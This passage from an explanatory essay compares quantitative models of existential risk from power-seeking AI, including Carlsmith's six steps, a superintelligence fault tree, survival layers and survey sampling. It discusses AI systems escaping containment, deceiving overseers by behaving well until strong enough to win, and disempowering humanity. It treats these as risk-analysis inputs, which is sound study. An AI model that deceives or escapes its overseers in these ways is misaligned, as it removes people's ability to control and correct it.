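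Carlsmith thought that asking about a near-ideal future was too broad because it would bring in the misuse of safe AI, dangers unrelated to AI, and futures that are disappointing but not catastrophic. Lifland answered that even someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes needs to know which states would be stable enough to prevent them.

Lifland acknowledged that his way of looking at the problem shouldn't, in principle, change the answer. But the two questions differ when there is a deadline, because humanity could reach 2070 with its power intact but no lasting protection, and Carlsmith's model would count that as avoiding catastrophe. Lifland's objection is therefore a stronger argument against taking comfort in a low total than against the total itself. One can also take his advice and still use the six steps, as he did when he arrived at 30%. Some other models start from the routes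 to survival instead.

### Carlsmith's shorter version

Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage fallacy when he wrote the report. He argued that using very few steps, or estimating the total directly, carries the opposite risk, because it can hide how many things have to happen. So even if multiplying many steps biases the total, these alternatives aren't necessarily better.

An online commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* multiplied only two probabilities, a 60% chance that someone would build APS systems by 2035 and about a 50% chance of existential catastrophe if so, to get about 30%. Even if the first figure were only 10%, the product would be about 5%, as high as Carlsmith's estimate for the period to 2070. The commenter therefore thought Carlsmith's estimate failed a sanity check.

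The calculation is easy to follow, but its 50% has to cover alignment, deployment, the response to warnings and recovery from failure. Carlsmith's six figures imply only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if APS systems become feasible by 2070. The commenter was right that an early arrival would leave less time for safety research, so the figure for 2035 should be higher than 8%, but how much higher depends on the steps that the short version doesn't estimate separately.

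Carlsmith tested his estimate against a version with three steps:

1. APS systems become feasible by 2070: 65%.
2. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy: 35%.
3. Deployed unsafe systems disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe: 20%.

The product for the three-step version is 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the six-step version. If Carlsmith's reluctance to give high probabilities had greatly lowered the original figure, halving the number of steps should have produced a higher one.

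The three-step version drops the requirement for strong incentives, so it covers every catastrophe in the six-step version and possibly a few more. Its probability should therefore be at least as high, but it is slightly lower. Raising the last step from 20% to 25% would bring it to 5.7%, which shows how much a five-point change in one answer can move a three-step product. The mismatch itself is too small to matter, since Carlsmith used round numbers and described both totals as about 5%.

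The close agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Carlsmith admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises, and he had tried to make his probabilities consistent across all the versions. He found the cross-check somewhat helpful but didn't think it did much to remove possible biases. Someone who has recently concluded that the risk is 5% can easily choose three plausible numbers that give the same result. Rohin Shah reached a similar total, but he used the same six steps, so his result can't show whether those steps push people towards low totals.

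Soares thought three steps were better than six. Carlsmith replied that three was close to the minimum, since advanced AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to deal with it. Reasonable people can be unsure about each for different reasons. He also said that adding many more premises might be valuable if it revealed hidden requirements, though he didn't attempt it.

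His last defence is that his total is a lower bound, though he thought most of the plausible scenarios passed through all six steps. For instance, almost any scenario in which AI takes power involves more than a trillion dollars of damage. He told Soares he didn't think the scenarios that miss a step made up more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI, and the extra percentage point or two he allowed for them is much less than half.

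Carlsmith's 5% is a lower bound in the sense that it leaves out some scenarios. The true risk is guaranteed to be at least 5% only if his six probabilities are correct. If he was too pessimistic about Disempowerment, for example, the true risk could be well below 5% even with every omitted scenario included.

### Stated totals and products

If people multiply badly chosen probabilities, the product may differ from what they believe when they consider the question as a whole. Nine reviewers gave figures for all six steps. The table compares the product of each reviewer's figures with the total they stated, both as percentages.

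| Forecaster | Product of the six steps | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 44 | 65 |
| Lifland | 30 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 11 | 12 |
| Nanda | 9 | 9 |
| Tarsney | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Anonymous 1 (software engineer) | 2.3 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Superforecasters (medians, May 2023) | 0.2 | 1 |

Eight of the nine reviewers stated a total within about a percentage point of the product of their step probabilities. Most of them probably got the total by multiplying, so the agreement is weak evidence that they would have given the same number without the steps.

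Kokotajlo is the exception, and his gap looks deliberate. In his review, he raised the multiple-stage fallacy and argued that forecasters should defer at least a little to more pessimistic people. He gave Timelines 77%, so his total of 65% requires about an 84% chance that everything else goes wrong once APS systems are feasible. His figures for the other five steps give only 57%. Spread evenly over all six steps, the difference would raise the typical answer only from 87% to 93%. Some of it could also come from catastrophes that skip a step. But if he believes the 65%, at least some of his published step probabilities may be too low, and anyone who uses them to find where he disagrees with Carlsmith will understate his pessimism.

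The superforecasters' stated total is about five times the product of their medians. This looks like stronger evidence of the fallacy, but medians can produce such a gap even when every forecaster is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people answer questions about two steps:

| | First step | Second step, given the first | Own total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
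| Forecaster C | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 9% |

Each person multiplied correctly, but the product of the step medians is 1%, while the median total is 9%. A and B each gave a high probability to a different step, and taking the median of each column discards both high answers. The product of the medians can also exceed the median total. If C had answered 90% to both questions, the product would be 81% and the median total would still be 9%.

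We therefore can't tell from the difference between 0.2% and 1% whether the superforecasters fell for the fallacy. That would require comparing each person's total with the product of the probabilities they gave for the steps.

The question Good Judgment added to its survey asked the forecasters for this kind of comparison. Carlsmith quotes the question in his post about the results but gives no tally of the answers.

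Even a clear majority answering "no" would have been limited evidence. The forecasters had already worked through the six steps, so their direct estimates were not independent of those steps. They could also tell from the question which way the suspected bias ran, and this might have led some to look for it. A cleaner test would be to randomly assign forecasters to estimate either only the total or only the steps, then compare the answers.

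## Models that give social choices a different place

Carlsmith's six steps lead in sequence from the invention of APS systems to catastrophe, and none of them is a decision not to build the systems. Other authors have divided the problem differently. Their models define catastrophe in different ways and cover different periods, so we can't use their totals to confirm or refute his 5% estimate. But the models show how an estimate changes when a ban or a failure of containment has its own probability.

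### A fault tree for superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree, a type of diagram with which engineers study how something such as a nuclear power station could fail. The tree starts with the failure at the top and works backwards to the events that could cause it. Events are joined by an AND gate if all of them have to happen, and by an OR gate if any one is enough.

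The choice of gate makes a large difference to the result. If three independent events each have a 10% chance, an AND gate, which requires all three, gives 0.1%, while an OR gate, which requires at least one, gives about 27%. Carlsmith's model, drawn as a fault tree, would be one AND gate with six events below it.

Barrett and Baum model a narrower catastrophe. People create a "seed AI" that can improve itself or build better successors, until the resulting AI is far more intelligent than humans in every respect. It gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, then uses that advantage to cause a disaster such as human extinction. They don't count losing control to the AI as a catastrophe in itself, whereas Carlsmith was 95% sure it would be one.

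Six conditions must all hold:

1. Superintelligence is possible by this route.
2. Someone creates a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. People fail to give the AI safe goals.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Building is therefore a separate condition. Below it, OR gates separate the kinds of seed AI that someone might create, such as a program of new design or a digital copy of a human brain. An AND gate joins the three stages of copying a brain: scanning it, translating the scan into a usable form and running the simulation. This means a government could prevent brain copying by stopping the scans alone, but it would have to block every route to prevent seed AI altogether.

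Containment covers limits on self-improvement and limits on what a finished superintelligence can do. Developers might disconnect the system from the outside world or allow it only to answer questions. Other AI systems might police it, or people might enhance their own abilities enough to keep up if its progress were slow. These measures have to work before the AI gains its decisive advantage, because at that point containment has by definition failed. After that, people can only try to deter the AI by convincing it that a catastrophe isn't in its own interest, and this wouldn't give them back control even if it worked.

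The tree has no separate condition for release. Keeping a system cut off from the world counts as containment. A developer who releases a system without any containment may lack the means to contain it, doubt that containment would work, or want the AI to take over.

Some human choices also come under the fourth condition. Barrett and Baum's list of ways people could fail to give an AI safe goals includes making no attempt, as well as flawed theory, faulty implementation and interference by an adversary. If researchers solved the technical problem and a company in a hurry ignored the solution, the fault tree would include the resulting catastrophe, while Carlsmith's total might leave it out.

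### Decisions without probabilities

Barrett and Baum combine the fault tree with an influence diagram, which shows how a decision would change the chance of an event. The decisions they consider include funding safety research, confining AI systems and setting up boards to review risky projects. A board could refuse to approve a project, move money to safer ones or insist on containment. A board would work best against projects that need a large dedicated team. A national board couldn't review foreign projects without a treaty, and any board might miss secret ones.

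Carlsmith estimates what people will do, but a decision in an influence diagram has no probability, because the person using the diagram is the one making the decision. Suppose a review board would lower the chance of anyone creating a seed AI from 60% to 30%. A government deciding whether to set up a board can work with those two figures. A forecaster also has to estimate how likely the government is to set one up. If that chance is 40%, the overall chance of a seed AI is 0.40 × 30% + 0.60 × 60%, or 48%.

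In two places, Barrett and Baum are unsure whether to use an AND gate or an OR gate. One concerns the safety measures developers take before an AI starts improving itself and those they take while it improves. If either set of measures is enough to keep the AI's goals safe, the goals are unsafe only when both fail, which is an AND gate. If both sets are needed, one failure makes the goals unsafe, which is an OR gate. If each set has an independent 30% chance of failing, the chance of unsafe goals is 9% with the AND gate and 51% with the OR gate. Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about a similar question, whether survival requires several things to go right, and better estimates of the individual steps wouldn't have resolved their disagreement.

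The paper is also ambiguous about containment. It says containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail "or" the superintelligence escapes, but the next sentence describes an AI that has both become superintelligent and escaped. Anyone assigning probabilities would have to decide whether either event is enough for containment to fail or both are required.

### Putting numbers on the tree

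Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, because they thought rigorous estimates would need much more research. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) then made some rough estimates in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They used the six conditions to compare the views of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had criticised the book.

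The percentages below are Baum and colleagues' interpretation of the two men's arguments. The last column weights each argument by how plausible Baum's team found it.

| Condition | Bostrom's arguments | Goertzel's arguments | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60 | 50 | 51 |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 90 | 40 | 55 |
| The AI doesn't make its own goals safe | 95 | 50 | 90.5 |
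| Product | 51 | 10 | 25 |

Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about containment because they disagree about deception. Bostrom thinks an AI might behave well while it is weak and turn on people once it is strong enough to win. Goertzel thinks it would reveal its bad values first, because lies quickly become hard to keep consistent. Baum and colleagues gave Goertzel's view 90% of the weight, but their containment estimates for the two men differ by only ten points, because spotting bad values is only one part of containment. If Bostrom's column used Goertzel's 50%, its product would fall only from 51% to 43%. Most of the fivefold gap between the totals comes from the two conditions about goals.

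The table leaves out the other three conditions (superintelligence is possible, deterrence fails and somebody creates a seed AI) because Baum and colleagues set them all to 100% for convenience. The decision to build is therefore in the model but doesn't affect the result. Baum and colleagues say that its probability should be far below 100%, so their weighted total of 25% is probably too high. If that probability were 50%, the total would be about 13%, and if it were 10%, the total would be about 2.5%.

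They also show how one decision can affect several conditions. Strict confinement makes containment less likely to fail, but an AI that has little contact with people may find it harder to learn what they value. Suppose confinement lowers the chance that containment fails from 51% to 40%, but raises the chance that people fail to give the AI safe goals from 55% to 70%. The product of the two stays at 28%, so confinement does not reduce the risk. A forecaster who considers only the containment condition would expect the risk to fall by about a fifth.

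### Ways for humanity to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival instead of catastrophe. The three philosophers describe four ways in which humanity might survive AI:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
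- Oversight: some systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They treat these as layers of protection, any one of which is enough. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If t, b, a and o are the chances that the technical plateau, the ban, alignment and oversight succeed, each given that the layers before it have failed, then

P(doom) = (1 − t) × (1 − b) × (1 − a) × (1 − o)

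If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 6.25%. It is about 66% if each has a 10% chance, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. Cappelen and colleagues also describe an "alignment fan", who gives the layers 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% in the order above, for a risk of 21.6%, and a "cultural plateau fan", who gives them 5%, 30%, 20% and 10%, for a risk of 47.9%. These figures are examples rather than forecasts. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that fairly conservative assumptions still leave a risk of at least 5%, and that anyone who considers the danger negligible must be very confident in some of the layers.

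This version puts more pressure on sceptics to explain what will save humanity. Someone who thinks "something will stop it" has to say whether that is a ban, a scientific obstacle, or a working method of control.

"Doom" here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of human autonomy. It excludes a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of personal freedom. Carlsmith would probably count that outcome as human disempowerment.

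### What a ban does to the total

The ban has its own factor in the formula, so its direct effect is easy to calculate. The table varies the chance of a successful ban and keeps each person's other three answers fixed. All figures are percentages, and the rows combine Cappelen and colleagues' examples with new values for the ban.

| Example | No chance of a ban | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
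| Pessimist (10% for each other layer) | 72.9 | 65.6 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 36.5 | 7.3 |
| Cultural plateau fan | 68.4 | 61.6 | 54.7 | 47.9 | 34.2 | 6.8 |
| Alignment fan | 27.0 | 24.3 | 21.6 | 18.9 | 13.5 | 2.7 |
| Moderate optimist (50% for each other layer) | 12.5 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 6.3 | 1.3 |

A 50% chance of a ban halves everyone's total. This lowers the pessimist's total by 36 percentage points and the moderate optimist's by about 6. People who disagree about alignment will therefore disagree about how much a ban is worth, even if they agree about how likely a ban is.

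Keeping the other answers fixed is a simplification, because competent governments would make both a ban and effective oversight more likely.

A ban must also last for the whole period a model covers, which ends in 2070 in Carlsmith's model but runs for a few thousand years in *AI Survival Stories*. If a ban has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, independently of other years, it has about a 64% chance of lasting 45 years and almost no chance of lasting a thousand. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly risk would have to be no more than about 0.07%. A forecaster can therefore think a ban would probably hold until 2070 and still give this layer a very low probability.

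Cappelen and colleagues consider several forms a ban could take. Governments might allow current systems and forbid stronger ones, but the line between them would be hard to draw. They might also monitor the specialized chips needed to train large models, or forbid machine learning altogether. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that public debate, persuasion by AI systems themselves, or accidents might overcome the doubts and rivalries that hinder a ban. None of the past cases of restraint they mention has shaped a technology over a thousand years.

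Oversight has the same problem of time. People must keep catching dangerous systems as those systems become more powerful, and every method of catching them can fail. New abilities may appear before anyone knows how to control them. Even if methods of control usually keep up with new abilities, the risk from the periods when they fall behind can add up to a high total over a thousand years.

### Could preventing accidents make a ban less likely?

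Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are one of the more plausible routes to a ban, so they argue that safety research that prevents an accident could also prevent a ban. In their example, safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody acts to stop further development, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

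Their formula can show when this matters. Suppose a safety project raises the chance that oversight works by five percentage points but, by preventing frightening accidents, lowers the chance of a ban by five. For the cultural plateau fan, the total risk rises from 47.9% to 48.5%. For the alignment fan, who has more confidence in oversight, it falls from 21.6% to 21.0%. The two effects nearly cancel in both cases, and whether the project helps depends on the other probabilities.

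Assuming equal effects, as this example does, favors the argument, because most accidents would do little to produce a lasting worldwide ban. An accident would have to be clearly the fault of AI, and developers would have to be unable to blame a person or offer a simple fix. Cappelen and colleagues accept that preventing a particular accident may barely reduce the chance of a ban, and that the accident's direct harm also counts. They suggest using accidents and near misses better to argue for restrictions. An advocate for a ban could do that without opposing safety research.

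### Are there other ways to survive?

Dung objects in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that the four stories may not cover every safe future. If they don't, multiplying the chances that they fail may overestimate the risk. For example, many superhuman AI systems might keep gaining power without destroying humanity. There would be no plateau in such a future, and some versions of it don't fit the other stories well either.

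*AI Survival Stories* briefly considers hostile AI systems locked in stable conflict with one another, and treats this as an unusual case of oversight. This broadens the meaning of oversight a good deal, since humans need not be overseeing anything. A forecaster who accepts this definition should include the chance of such a stalemate in the estimate for the oversight layer. One who leaves it out, and thinks humanity would survive in a fifth of the worlds where all four layers fail, should lower the 6.25% to 5%.

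Carlsmith's model has the opposite weakness, since a missing route to catastrophe makes its total too low.

Deterrence may be another gap, since it has its own condition in the fault tree but no layer in *AI Survival Stories*. In their responses to critics, Cappelen and colleagues doubted that people could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves. Baum and colleagues had made a similar assumption by giving deterrence a 100% chance of failing.

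### Sampling from people's answers

In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates kept most of Carlsmith's structure but collected new estimates through a survey. Bates entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, the charity that started the Good Judgment exercise. Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk answered the survey, and fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert.

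The survey assumed that someone had invented AGI, and it set no 2070 deadline. It also added a step for whether people would deliberately give the AI a catastrophic task. The table gives the average answers as percentages. Each one is conditional on those above it, except in the last two rows.

| Step | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2 | 95.1 |
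| Alignment is much harder at first | 72.8 | 75.6 |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5 | 69.3 |
| AGI meets inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1 | 85.9 |
| AGI permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0 | 75.9 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| Product of the steps | 18.7 | 29.6 |
| Direct estimate of the total | 23.2 | 39.1 |

The 85% is higher than Carlsmith's 65% for High-Impact Failures, but respondents were asked whether AGI would be in a position to do a lot of damage, while Carlsmith's figure is for actual damage of a trillion dollars. Their 57% for disempowerment is more surprising, because it is higher than Carlsmith's 40% even though he assumed that the damage had already happened.

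Experts were less hopeful about stopping an AI that was trying to take over. This explains a little over half of the difference between the two products, though Bates thought it explained almost all of it. Replacing the 57% with the experts' 75.9% raises the product for all respondents only to about 25%, compared with 29.6% for experts.

The step about catastrophic tasks separates an AI that is out of control from one that people are using to do harm. Leaving out deliberate misuse lowers the product from about 30% to 18.7% without making the world any safer, because the estimate just no longer covers some human choices.

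### Why the typical result is lower than the average

Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to why humans have found no alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers, so a single result could combine the views of six people. Bates repeated this 5,000 times, with new random picks each time.

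Suppose, for example, that each of two steps is equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%, independently of the other. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their average is 25%, but their median is 9%. One low step makes the total low, and a high step can't make up for it, because multiplying by a probability never raises a product. With six such steps, the average is about 1.6% and the median about 0.07%, while the one combination in 64 where all six are 90% gives 53%.

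The survey produced the same lopsided pattern. In more than half of the runs the risk was below 3%, but in about one in twenty it was 50% or more. Bates summarised the results as 1.6%, using an average of the odds that gives extremely low results a lot of influence. The simple average was about 9.6%.

The low typical figure doesn't by itself show that people should expect a lower risk. In the two-step example, someone who finds all four combinations equally likely should put the risk of catastrophe at 25%, not 9%. If the steps are independent, the simple average of the totals equals the product of the steps' simple averages, so sampling doesn't change the average. Someone who treats the 5,000 runs as equally likely descriptions of the world should put the risk at 9.6%. Bates acknowledged that people could dispute whether 1.6% was fair betting odds, and cared more about the spread of results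 than about any single number. The spread is useful because a funder might want to find out which kind of world we live in before spending heavily on precautions.

The main criticism of the method is that it mixes different people's answers at random. Suppose one person gives every step 10% and another gives every step 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of 0.0001% and about 94%, so a forecaster who trusts them equally should say 47%. Mixing their answers independently gives an average of only about 2.6%, because most runs combine steps from both people. But the two probably disagree about a cause that the steps share, so if the first person is wrong about one step, their other answers should be trusted less too.

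The survey's respondents were much less consistent, but mixing their answers still lowered the estimated risk. When a check in the online discussion of the essay kept each person's answers together, the simple average rose from 9.6% to about 17.3%, and the average based on odds rose from 1.6% to about 2.3%. The pattern remained lopsided, but mixing had reduced the simple average by almost half. The 17.3% is also fairly close to the 18.7% that Bates got by multiplying the average answers for each step. The much lower headline figure therefore depends heavily on the choice of summary and the assumption of independence, and is weak evidence that respondents had overestimated the risk.

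### Where each model puts the choices

Models built from conditions or layers are more useful for estimating total risk than for choosing a policy. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, finds that analyses of catastrophic AI risk are difficult to use directly for deciding which safeguards to prioritize or how much risk to accept. It also describes event trees, which engineers use alongside fault trees. An event tree starts with an incident and follows what happens as each safety system or human response succeeds or fails.

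This makes it easier to follow what happens after a choice. Suppose a developer has built a dangerous system and has a 70% chance of releasing it. If the developer releases it, people fail to regain control in 20% of cases. If the developer withholds it, the system has a 30% chance of escaping anyway, and people then fail to regain control in 40% of cases because they are unprepared. The total chance of losing control is 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40, or 17.6%. A single chain of steps that ran through release would give 14%, because it would leave out the risk that a withheld system escapes.

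The table compares the models by where a forecaster would put three social choices.

| Model | Refusing to build | Withholding release | Regaining control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Folded into Incentives or High-Impact Failures | Folded into Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures | Own step after a large failure (Disempowerment); earlier correction folded into High-Impact Failures |
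| Barrett and Baum | Own condition (someone creates a seed AI) | Folded into containment | Missing once the AI has a decisive advantage; containment comes earlier, and deterrence could only limit the harm |
| Baum and colleagues | Own condition, but set so that someone always builds | Folded into containment | Missing, as in Barrett and Baum; deterrence always fails |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Own layer (cultural plateau) | No layer of its own; could fit under oversight | Folded into oversight |
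| Bates | Missing, because the survey assumes that AGI exists | Folded into the steps on alignment and damaging inputs | Own step (disempowerment) |
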